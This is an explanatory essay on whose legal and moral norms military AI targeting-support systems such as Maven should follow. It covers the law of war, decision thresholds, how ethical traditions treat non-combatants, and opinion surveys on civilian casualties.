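# Whose legal and moral norms should military AI decision support follow?

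## What does an AI decision-support system do, and why must someone choose its norms?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a decision that a person still makes. Armed forces use such software to plan repairs, move supplies, run wargames and decide what to attack. A targeting system may combine drone video, satellite images and phone signals, mark objects that look like vehicles or weapons, rank the possible targets, estimate how many bystanders a strike would harm and suggest which aircraft to send. An officer reads the result and decides. Security agencies follow a similar process when they score people for risk and then choose whom to search or detain.

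Somebody has to decide who counts as a fighter, how confident the software must be before it marks someone as one, and how many bystanders are too many. People and governments disagree about these standards, but the software will apply some standard anyway, even if it is only a default setting that nobody examined.

### From sensor data to a suggested strike

Militaries have used computer aids for decades, and the older ones mostly follow rules that a programmer wrote. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always yields the same output for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. The paper also cautions that the word "support" assumes the software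 helps its user, when in many cases it appears to weaken the user's role in the decision.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions. A system can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a target or a course of action. Some systems do only one of these. In targeting, a force sets its goals, identifies targets and matches weapons to them, carries out the mission, and assesses the result. Most present uses of AI fall in the last three of these four phases. When a force is identifying targets, a system may nominate a man because his daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. During the mission, Israel's "Where's Daddy?"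 system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already picked reaches a given place.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that grew out of a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects on the same screen. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lets analysts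 ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

With these systems, a small staff can select targets quickly. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly twenty people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September. How much it shaped particular strikes is harder to establish. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called its exact role in Iran unclear. Two months later, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cited senior US officials who said that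 the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force with no further human step once a person has switched it on. It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier will attack, whereas a person still has to believe a decision-support system's mistake and act on it.

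That safeguard can be weak. Blanchard and Bruun point to the US Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides to fire, and an auto-fire mode, where the system engages targets by itself. A setting therefore determines whether the same machine acts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. People also tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, especially under time pressure, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An officer who approves each suggestion within seconds has turned a decision-support system into something close to an autonomous weapon.

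### The law of war

Two separate bodies of law govern war. The law on going to war (*jus ad bellum*) concerns whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter allows this only in self-defence or following a decision of the Security Council. The law on conduct in war (*jus in bello*) concerns how the fighting proceeds, and it binds both aggressor and defender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law on conduct in war, gives two reasons for the separation in *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*. Each side in a war claims to be the victim of aggression, so rules that depended on who was in the right would be disputed too. And people affected by war need protection whichever side they belong to.

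Writers disagree about what to call the second body of law. The ICRC and many scholars say "international humanitarian law", to stress the protection of civilians, while military writers tend to prefer "the laws and customs of armed conflict". Crimes of War's *Jus ad Bellum / Jus in Bello* explains that military writers prefer this name because they see the rules as growing out of the practice of war and serving the armies of states. The rules are the same under either name. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined but several military powers have not, sets them out in their modern form. Three of the rules apply to nearly every targeting decision.

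The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A gunner may shell a tank in a wheat field but may not aim at the farmer ploughing nearby. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt, the treaty requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is not in military use.

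Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander may destroy a large arms depot even though the blast will probably damage a farmhouse across the road. But destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would be excessive on almost any reading. The test depends on what the planner could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

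Precautions are the steps a force must take to get the first two right: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A planner who wants to destroy a munitions factory and can choose the hour should choose one when the workers are at home.

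The law does not define "excessive", "feasible" or "doubt" numerically. Zhou and Greipl, a legal adviser at the ICRC and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argued in 2024 that the evaluations these terms require are too complex and context-dependent to convert into formulas or numerical values. They hold that a system's output may inform the judgement that a strike is lawful but must not replace it. That seems right as an account of the law, but it leaves a practical difficulty. A program that marks likely fighters needs a cutoff, and any cutoff serves as a rough numerical stand-in for "doubt", whether or not anyone intended one.

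### Lawful, right and ordered

The law of war generally permits an attack on a conscript asleep in his barracks, because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces. A pacifist and a general will disagree about whether killing him is morally right. The attacking force's own orders may also forbid the strike, perhaps because ceasefire talks are under way. What is lawful, what is morally right and what a commander has ordered are separate questions, so saying that a decision-support system follows the rules means little unless someone specifies which rules.

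Rules of engagement, the third kind of rule, can change the fastest. They are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said publicly in September 2025 that he had done away with "stupid rules of engagement". This did not change the law of war. But if a targeting system hides every target within 500 metres of a hospital because the orders require it, those targets will appear on the screen once the orders are withdrawn. An operator who sees only the screen may not notice that the policy has changed.

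Orders can also be unlawful. The ICRC warns that a decision-support system cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy. The system will reproduce the policy's effects faster and on a larger scale.

### Errors of fact and choices of norm

If a drone crew fires on forty wedding guests at a farmhouse because it mistook them for fighters, it has made a factual error that a sharper camera or a phone call to someone in the village might have prevented. But a better camera could not have settled how sure the crew had to be before firing, because that is not a question of fact.

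Real cases usually involve both factual questions and norms. In October 2019, during the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an early Maven system detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports the account of Barakat, a passenger who lost an arm. He said that he and two friends, both of whom died, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, somebody made a factual error, although the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander still had to apply a norm to decide whether a vehicle moving near a raid was reason enough to attack.

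The most serious recent case is the strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children (senators' letter, Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying US media accounts of the Pentagon's investigation, US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and analysts recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which built Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

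So the disaster stemmed from a false belief about a building. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers working from the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The treaty's presumption in favour of schools applies only when someone is in doubt, so an outdated record that looks certain does not trigger it. Norms must therefore set how old a record may be before a planner has to check it again, and who is responsible for checking. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied such a norm when it called the reliance on outdated data a failure to take all feasible precautions.

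Developers can measure factual error and reduce it. According to older Pentagon figures, which Military Times cites from a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to indicate much about current models. It is less certain that better recognition has spared civilians. The ICRC acknowledges that careful use of AI could spare them, for instance by collecting public information about where they are. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose as AI was introduced, but this does not show that AI caused the rise.

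Even when a system's probabilities are reliable, how sure a force should be before attacking depends on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. Suppose a system gives each person a probability *p* of being a fighter, and that of every hundred people with a score of 0.92, ninety-two are fighters. Let *C* be how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake and *F* how bad it is to let a fighter go. A force that wants only to minimize the expected badness will attack when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *F*). If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If it considers killing the civilian nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if ninety-nine times as bad, 0.99.

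If two hundred men each have a score of 0.92, the two more cautious forces get different target lists. The force with a threshold of 0.9 gets a list of all two hundred, about sixteen of whom are civilians, while the force with a threshold of 0.99 gets an empty list. Both forces have the same data and the same model, and neither has made a mistake about the facts.

Better sensors would push the scores towards 0 or 1 and leave fewer people in between, so there would be less disagreement over thresholds, and with perfect information there would be none. People would still disagree about whether a militia's cook or accountant counts as a fighter, and about how many neighbours may die along with someone who certainly does. Using the formula at all is also a moral choice, which some people would reject because they deny that anyone may weigh a civilian's life against a fighter's escape in this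 way. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a decision-support system exists to give a simplified picture of the battlefield, so harm can follow from what its designers decided to leave out, even when every component works as they intended.

### Pluralism, relativism and universalism

Philosophers have three broad ways of understanding disagreements about questions such as how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare enemy civilians.

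A universalist holds that at least some moral norms apply to everyone, whatever their culture or government. If one of those norms requires soldiers to accept a certain risk, it applies to soldiers in every army, and an army that thinks otherwise is wrong. Universalists can still disagree about what the norms are.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society or a moral framework. On this view, an army's moral judgment can be right by its own society's standards and wrong by another's, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank the two. A strike usually involves two societies, the attacker's and the target's, so telling a targeting system to follow the local standard doesn't settle which society's standard it should use. Relativism gives no reason to prefer the attacker's.

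Moral pluralism is the view that several moral outlooks can be reasonable and can conflict. Unlike relativism, it allows that some outlooks are wrong. A pluralist might think that one army may reasonably ask more of its soldiers than another does, but that it is unreasonable for an army to give enemy civilians no weight at all. Many people combine positions and are universalists about the deliberate killing of children but pluralists about risk to soldiers.

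### Four parties to the choice

At least four parties may bring different norms to one system. The developer builds the AI model, the integrator fits it into a military system, the user is the force that acts on the system's output, and the affected population lives where the force uses the system. For Maven in the Iran war, reporting named Anthropic as the developer of the language model, Claude. Palantir was the integrator, Central Command was a user, and the people of Minab were part of the affected population.

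Each of the first three has some influence over the result. Anthropic's terms of service restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in 2026 the company and the Pentagon came into conflict over those restrictions. An integrator shapes what the screen displays. It can choose to compare strike options by time, distance and fuel, as in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, and it could also include expected civilian harm and set how heavily that counts. The user writes the rules of engagement and decides how many minutes an officer gets for each target.

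The affected population has no contract with any of them. It often knows facts that the others don't. Anyone in Minab, for example, could have told a planner that the building was a school. A low threshold puts this population at the most risk, while a high one puts more of the risk on the force that sets it, because fighters can escape and later shoot at its soldiers.

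## How far do ethical traditions and populations agree about right conduct in war?

Most ethical traditions that deal with war list people whom fighters should leave alone, and these lists overlap a good deal. The traditions disagree about the exceptions, about who may start a war, and about whether a soldier fighting for a bad cause has any right to kill. Opinion surveys show a similar pattern. Large majorities in most countries want armies to avoid harming civilians, but many people change their answer when the question mentions a town full of civilians.

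### Who should be spared

In the 630s Abu Bakr, the first caliph, sent an army to Syria with orders that the jurist Malik ibn Anas later recorded in his law book, the *Muwatta*. The soldiers were not to kill women, children or the old, cut down fruit trees, or slaughter animals except for food, and they were to leave hermits in peace. Later Muslim jurists disagreed about the reason for such orders, and therefore about who was protected. Abu Hanifa's school held that people become liable to attack by fighting, so a hermit or a blind man is safe. Al-Shafi'i, in the harsher of two opinions that later writers attribute to him, held that unbelief alone made an adult man liable to attack, even if he was a hermit.

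Chapter 20 of Deuteronomy, the main biblical text for Jewish thought on war, also protects fruit trees and requires an army to offer terms before it besieges a city. If a distant city refuses, the army is to kill the men and spare the women and children. In the cities of Canaan, it is to leave nothing alive. Rabbis later ruled that this last command no longer applied, because the Canaanite nations had long since mixed with others and nobody could identify them. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, wrote that besiegers must leave one side of a city open so that people can escape.

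In the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic about a war between cousins, the two armies agree before the first day's fighting that nobody may strike drummers, weapon-bearers, or a man who is fleeing, has lost his weapon or is fighting someone else. These are mostly rules of fair combat among warriors. Kautilya shows little interest in fair combat in the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian manual of statecraft, and devotes whole chapters to poison, assassins and stirring up treason. Yet even he tells troops who storm a fort to spare those who have surrendered, dropped their weapons or are not fighting.

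In China in the third century BC, the Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote that a true king's army does not kill the old and weak or trample the crops. Mencius, an earlier Confucian, condemned the state of Qi because its troops killed fathers, bound sons and pulled down ancestral temples after invading neighbouring Yan. The followers of Mozi, the Confucians' main early rivals, argued that wars of aggression are themselves wrong, partly because they ruin harvests and kill townspeople.

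African traditions are too varied for one summary, and people passed most of them on by word of mouth. Somali customary law, which is among the better recorded, has a category called *biri-ma-geydo*, "spared from the spear", that covers women, children, the sick, the elderly, guests, religious men and peace envoys. Militias broke these rules on a huge scale after the Somali state collapsed in 1991, though people still invoked them.

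The clearest early Christian statement against killing the innocent came from Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian. He held in a 1539 lecture that nobody may intentionally kill innocent people, including the women and children of the Turks. Some Christians, including Quakers and Mennonites, also refuse to kill soldiers. Buddhism, on a plain reading, forbids this too, because its first precept forbids taking any life. In an early Pali discourse, a warrior asks the Buddha whether men who die fighting go to a heaven for heroes. The Buddha twice declines to answer, then says they go to hell.

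### What excuses harm, and who may authorise it

Most traditions allow exceptions to their prohibitions. Christian thinkers rely on the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. It can permit an act that will foreseeably kill innocent people if the act is not wrong in itself, their deaths are neither the aim nor the means of achieving it, and the good at stake is great enough. Vitoria used this reasoning to allow cannon fire on a fortress with innocent people inside. The modern legal rule of proportionality derives from this doctrine.

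Muslim jurists reached a similar conclusion when they considered human shields. Al-Ghazali, writing around 1100, imagined an enemy advancing behind Muslim prisoners. He allowed the defenders to shoot only if they had no alternative, were practically certain of disaster otherwise, and were protecting the whole community, not just one fortress. Osama bin Laden later defended killing American civilians with the much cruder argument that Americans had killed Muslim civilians first. Most Muslim scholars who addressed this argument rejected it.

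Secular and Christian just war thinkers disagree about whether the ban on killing the innocent has exceptions. Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher who revived the subject in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought a "supreme emergency" could justify one, and that Britain's early bombing of German cities might qualify while Britain stood alone and a Nazi victory looked imminent. The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe allowed no exceptions. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because he had ordered the atomic bombings.

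In the *Mahabharata*, the winning side breaks most of the rules it agreed to. Its warriors kill one enemy while he is trying to free his chariot wheel, and another after tricking him into believing that his son is dead. Krishna, the god who advises them, defends this by saying that the enemy cheated too and that they could not have won fairly. Readers have never agreed on whether the epic endorses his defence. Buddhist writers also made exceptions to the first precept, which forbids killing. In one Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain kills a robber out of compassion to save five hundred merchants. In the *Mahavamsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle, a king grieves over the thousands he has killed in battle, and monks console him by saying that only one and a half of them counted as human beings, because one was a full Buddhist and another a partial convert.

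Other traditions also limit protection to some groups. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Nuer of southern Sudan in the 1930s, described a convention that Nuer tribes fighting one another should leave women and children unharmed, but it did not extend to their neighbours the Dinka. A church council in 1139 banned crossbows, but only against Christians. Xunzi would spare the common people, but held that those who shield the enemy become enemies themselves. A system that followed Xunzi might mark as a target anyone who hides a fighter, whereas under modern law most people who do so remain civilians.

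A narrower disagreement is about how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians on the other side. Bohrer and Osiel set out three answers from a debate about Israel's military ethics in *Proportionality in Military Force*. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin put the safety of a state's own soldiers ahead of that of civilians outside its control. Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit give priority to civilians of any nationality. David Luban, an American legal philosopher, counts every life equally. All of them accept the principle of distinction. A decision-support system would rank the same options differently depending on which view it followed, for example when the choice is between an air strike that endangers ten nearby civilians and a ground raid that endangers four soldiers.

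The traditions also differ over who may authorise war. Aquinas required a sovereign's authority, along with a just cause and a right intention. Classical Sunni jurists reserved wars of expansion for the caliph but thought that every able person must help repel an invasion. Many Shia jurists have held that no one may order an offensive war until the hidden Imam, their absent leader, returns. Maimonides let a king fight an optional war only with the consent of the high court of seventy-one judges. In most Hindu texts war belongs to the king, and fighting is the duty of the warrior class. Somali clans left the decision largely to councils of elders. Early Buddhist texts have no real doctrine of authorisation, and later Buddhist kings claimed to be defending the faith.

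Mencius wrote that the old chronicles contained no just wars, because a just war is a punishment and equals cannot punish each other. He also thought local people would welcome a just invader with baskets of food. Mozi asked why people condemn a man who steals a peach and then praise a ruler who steals a country. The Mohists still accepted wars that punished tyrants on Heaven's behalf, and they became specialists in defending besieged towns.

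### Are soldiers on both sides equal?

Mencius and Aquinas see the armies in a war as morally unequal, like a policeman and a burglar. Modern law treats them as equals, and Walzer gives the best-known moral defence of doing so. He argues that soldiers on both sides become dangerous to others by taking up arms, and so lose their right not to be attacked but gain the right to attack enemy soldiers. He holds leaders responsible for starting an unjust war, since the soldiers are often conscripts and most of them believe what their government tells them.

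Jeff McMahan, an American moral philosopher, rejects the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people do not lose their right to life by defending themselves against a wrongful attack. If a guard shoots at bank robbers, the robbers do not gain a right to shoot back. He applies the same reasoning to war, so soldiers who only resist an invasion keep their right to life, and invaders wrong them by killing them. An invading conscript may have an excuse, such as fear of execution or ignorance of the facts, but that does not make the killing permissible.

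Suppose one country invades another without justification, and both use a system that recommends targets. A system built on Walzer's view would work the same way for either army, identifying enemy soldiers and military objects without needing information about who started the war. A system built on McMahan's view would recommend no targets to the invaders, except perhaps to prevent atrocities by the other side. For the defenders, it would rank enemy soldiers by how responsible they are for the invasion. If a barracks full of terrified conscripts and a headquarters full of volunteers who planned the attack had equal military value, it would recommend attacking the headquarters, while Walzer's system would rank the two equally.

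McMahan's view may be better moral philosophy, but I doubt that anyone could safely build such a system.

The software would need data on how freely each soldier had enlisted and what each believed. It would also need an entry for which side is in the right, and every government would name its own. McMahan similarly argues that, because each side thinks its cause is just, the law should keep treating soldiers on both sides equally even though they are not morally equal.

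Seth Lazar, a philosopher who has written at length against McMahan's position, identified another difficulty, which resembles the threshold problem in targeting software. If a small degree of responsibility for an unjust war is enough to make a person a legitimate target, many taxpayers and voters are legitimate targets. If a large degree is required, many soldiers are not, and even a just army can hardly fight. McMahan replies that most civilians contribute too little to justify attacking them, but he still has to say where the threshold is.

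Janina Dill, a scholar of war and international law at Oxford, wrote that armies face a "trilemma" in a 2015 article reprinted in the ILA American Branch's *Written Materials Feb 2026 webinar* (2026). An army can confine the fighting to what it needs to overcome the enemy's forces, pursue its political goals by the most efficient route, or harm only those who are morally liable. Each approach distributes harm differently. According to Dill, international law requires the first.

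### Is there a common core?

The Islamic, Jewish, Hindu, Confucian, Christian and Somali sources all give some protection to people who are not fighting, and several also protect those who have surrendered. At least three of them protect crops or fruit trees. Buddhist texts start from a broader ban that protects all of these people.

But traditions can agree on the words and still have different rules. The warriors of the *Mahabharata* agree not to strike a retreating soldier because it is dishonourable, while modern law allows attacks on retreating troops unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. "Women and children" is also a different category from "people who are not fighting", so software that relied on the first would protect a female sniper but not a male baker. The baker would be safer under the Hanafi rule than under al-Shafi'i's, although both schools accept Abu Bakr's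 orders.

Selective quotation makes the traditions look closer than they are. Someone looking for an ancient precedent for the Geneva Conventions can quote Deuteronomy's ban on cutting down fruit trees during a siege and omit the command, a few lines earlier, to kill the Canaanites. Kautilya's Arthashastra recommends mercy to the defeated, but it also repeatedly recommends poisoning enemies. Still, later interpreters often narrowed the harsh passages, as the rabbis did, so a tradition's oldest text is a poor guide to what its followers now accept.

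The remaining agreement is fairly limited. It consists of a strong presumption against deliberately killing small children, the helpless and those who have surrendered, and some of the texts make exceptions even to that. A developer could turn it into a list of people whom the software must never nominate as targets, and governments could use it as a starting point for shared regulation. The list would not specify how certain the developer must be that a man is a fighter, or how many neighbours may die with him.

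### What people say about civilians

The broadest survey on these questions, the ICRC's *People on War* (2016), is now a decade old. WIN/Gallup polled 17,762 people for it in sixteen countries, of which ten were affected by armed conflict and the others were Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Asked how fighters should behave when attacking to weaken the enemy, 83% said fighters should avoid civilians as much as possible, and 8% said they should attack civilians as well.

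The pollsters then asked whether attacking enemy fighters in populated villages or towns, "knowing that many civilians would be killed", was wrong or just part of war. In response, 59% called it wrong and 34% called it part of war. In 1999, 68% had called it wrong. The table gives some of the national results, and answers to a question about attacking hospitals, ambulances and health workers.

| Country | Fighters should avoid civilians as much as possible | Attacking fighters in populated towns is wrong | Attacking hospitals and health workers is wrong |
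|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Afghanistan | 99% | 81% | 98% |
| Ukraine | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| China | 88% | 75% | 76% |
| Russia | 75% | 68% | 76% |
| South Sudan | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 87% | 46% | 88% |
| United States | 78% | 36% | 76% |
| Israel | 88% | 23% | 66% |

The share choosing the protective answer fell by 65 percentage points between the first question and the second in Israel, and by 42 in the United States. It did not fall in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was bombing at the time. In the conflict-affected countries, 78% of people called attacks in populated towns wrong, compared with 50% in the other six. Part of this gap probably exists because people who live under bombardment judge it more harshly than people whose governments do the bombing. But South Sudan was at war and had among the lowest figures on all three questions, and Israelis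 and Palestinians were both less likely than Yemenis or Afghans to condemn such attacks.

These results need careful interpretation. Respondents who answered "part of war" may have been making a moral judgment or wearily describing what happens. People took the survey online in the United States and China, by telephone in Yemen and face to face in Afghanistan, and the Chinese and Russian samples were urban. All 802 Yemenis gave the same answer, with no refusals, which looks more like a shared public stance than 802 private opinions. The law permits some attacks of the kind described in the question about towns when the expected harm is not excessive, so the Yemeni answer is stricter than the law.

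Torture is a clearer test of agreement because the law bans it outright. The World Economic Forum's *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries* (2016) reports that 46% of Americans in the same survey accepted torturing captured enemy fighters to get important military information, as did 50% of Israelis and 70% of Nigerians. In 1999, 65% of Americans had rejected such torture. The ICRC also found that more than a third of all respondents thought that one side's violations entitle the other to commit them too, the same idea that bin Laden relied on.

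### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

When people answer general questions, they can endorse a principle without having to give anything up for it. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, two American political scientists, have spent years asking questions that involve a trade-off. In a 2015 experiment they asked Americans to choose between a ground invasion of Iran that would kill an estimated 20,000 US soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. CISAC's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports their conclusion that the public was unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons.

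Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran a similar experiment in four countries and found that Americans were not unusual, though some scholars had suspected they were. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use or the targeting of civilians, the British were consistently the least willing, and the French and Americans were about level in between. In all four countries, a majority or near-majority would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones, but support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Absolute prohibitions had little influence on the answers.

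*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) returned to the Iranian scenario with fourteen surveys. Expected American losses in a ground war ranged from unstated to 40,000, and the nuclear alternative would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. In the published tables, 15% preferred the strike that would kill 2 million when the question mentioned no troop losses, rising to 36% at the highest figure. So even with 40,000 American lives at stake, nearly two-thirds preferred the ground war, a less bleak result than the earlier work might suggest. The number of Iranian dead had a weaker effect on the most committed respondents. At the highest troop losses, 15% strongly preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 people, and 11% did when it would kill 2 million. With about 200 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

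When asked about conventional strikes, Americans reason more as the law does. *Not Just a War Theory* reports that they accept fewer civilian deaths when a target matters less, and that most would risk some American soldiers to save a larger number of foreign civilians. They still give the soldiers' lives heavy weight. In one scenario, a large strike on a meeting in Afghanistan would kill 180 more civilians than a smaller strike. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force American public and ethics of war* reports that 44% of Americans chose the large strike even when military leaders said it would make little difference to the war. Causing 180 extra deaths for almost no military gain would be very hard to defend under the law.

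People also respond to the kind of weapon. Sukin randomly varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the weapon in descriptions of military strikes, then asked a US sample to compare them. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, but respondents also preferred cyber attacks to conventional strikes, and conventional strikes to cluster munitions, when everything else was equal. A system that compared options only by expected deaths would leave out these preferences, whether or not they should count.

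### The view from underneath

In nearly all of this research, participants imagine strikes on somebody else. In 2015 Dill interviewed Afghans in Kabul whom the US-led coalition had injured or bereaved. She recruited a hundred people and excluded thirteen (Dill 2019, *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data*). The remaining eighty-seven had fled Helmand and Kandahar, two southern provinces with some of the worst fighting, and lived in camps for displaced people. They do not represent Afghanistan as a whole, and Dill did not claim they did.

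Seventy of them believed that the coalition had harmed them by accident while attacking the Taliban, and fourteen believed that it had meant to. Twenty-four of the seventy did not blame the coalition at all. Of the fourteen, twelve said that they blamed it, and none cleared it completely. Among those who thought the harm accidental but avoidable, 27% put all the blame on the other side, compared with 59% of those who thought it unavoidable. Many could not believe that such an advanced air force had failed to see them. One asked why Americans who could tell black chickens from white ones from the air couldn't recognise women and children. Better sensors, or a reputation for having them, may therefore make people on the ground less forgiving of mistakes.

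Distinction and precautions thus made sense to people who had never studied the law, but legal proportionality did not. The legal test weighs harm against the military importance of the attack, on which most had no view. They cared about what the war was for. When Dill asked whether killing civilians could be legitimate in pursuit of a legitimate war aim, 69 of the 77 who answered said yes, and several said they would accept deaths for the sake of a real peace. None of them thought the coalition's aims fully legitimate. On this point they were closer to McMahan than to Walzer or the law, and even a system that calculated legal proportionality perfectly would not have told them whether the war's aims justified the harm.

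### Do officers and experts agree?

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, tested whether training narrows the disagreement. They surveyed 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. The researchers stated that there was no less harmful way to achieve the same advantage. Participants could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number they had to name.

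Most academics and officers named a number, as the law would lead one to expect, while the public split fairly evenly among the three answers. Among those who named a number for the headquarters, the median was 125 civilian deaths for academics (middle half 50 to 500), 50 for officers (30 to 200) and 47.5 for the public (10 to 100). Academics and officers also allowed more deaths on average for the headquarters than for the air base, so they were following the principle of proportionality but disagreed about what it permitted. *Unreliable protection*, the later journal version (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020), concludes that this disagreement casts doubt on how well proportionality protects civilians, even when armies try to respect it.

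If someone set a targeting system's casualty limit by polling officers and averaging their answers, the choice between the mean and the median would matter more than almost any disagreement among the officers. A few officers gave very large numbers for the headquarters, so the mean was 11,448, more than two hundred times the median.

Answers varied with nationality but not with combat experience. American academics and officers tolerated more civilian deaths than the others did, and they also disagreed more among themselves. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* stresses that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones. Yet in the ICRC's survey the Israeli public had been the least likely to call attacks in populated towns wrong. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but an army's norms need not match its public's. A supplier that wanted to build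 in "Israeli values" or "American values" would have to decide which group's values to use, such as the army's or the public's.

Some military lawyers think surveys like these ask the wrong question. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen argued this in *Surveying Proportionality* (Just Security, 2015), about two surveys of the general public, one of them Dill's. A respondent told only the target and the number of dead lacks almost everything a commander would know, such as how the target fits into the campaign or what other weapons are available. The only sensible reply, they wrote, is "I need more information." They also feared that surveys encourage people to judge attacks by their results, when the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand.

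Dill answered in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, and the disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had looked. In Just Security's *A Reply to Janina Dill*, the three lawyers agreed that civilians' moral views matter for strategy and legitimacy, and objected only to using those views to decide whether a commander had broken the law. Opinio Juris' *So How Do We Assess Proportionality* (2015) accepted their warning about hindsight but disputed their claim that nobody can meaningfully assess an attack afterwards without full knowledge of the circumstances, and courts do have to make similar assessments.

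The Israeli study weakens the lawyers' position in one respect, because officers disagreed as well. If the standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, reasonable commanders apparently differ by a factor of six or more. But the scenarios were short, and some of the spread must come from officers imagining headquarters of different importance, as the Israeli law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer noted in commenting on the study. The results so far don't show how much officers would still disagree if they shared the same facts, which could be tested by giving them a full target file.

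Two other responses do not look for a number. Amichai Cohen, another of the commentators, argued that the law left "excessive" vague on purpose and that civilians get their real protection from procedure: gathering intelligence, planning around civilians, warning them and investigating afterwards. He added that in the few cases where international courts had convicted anyone under the proportionality rule, the attacker had also failed to take precautions. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, suggests turning to virtue ethics, which would focus on the commander's character. Cohen's proposal is much easier to build into software, because a system can check whether someone has verified a target but not whether the commander is a decent person.

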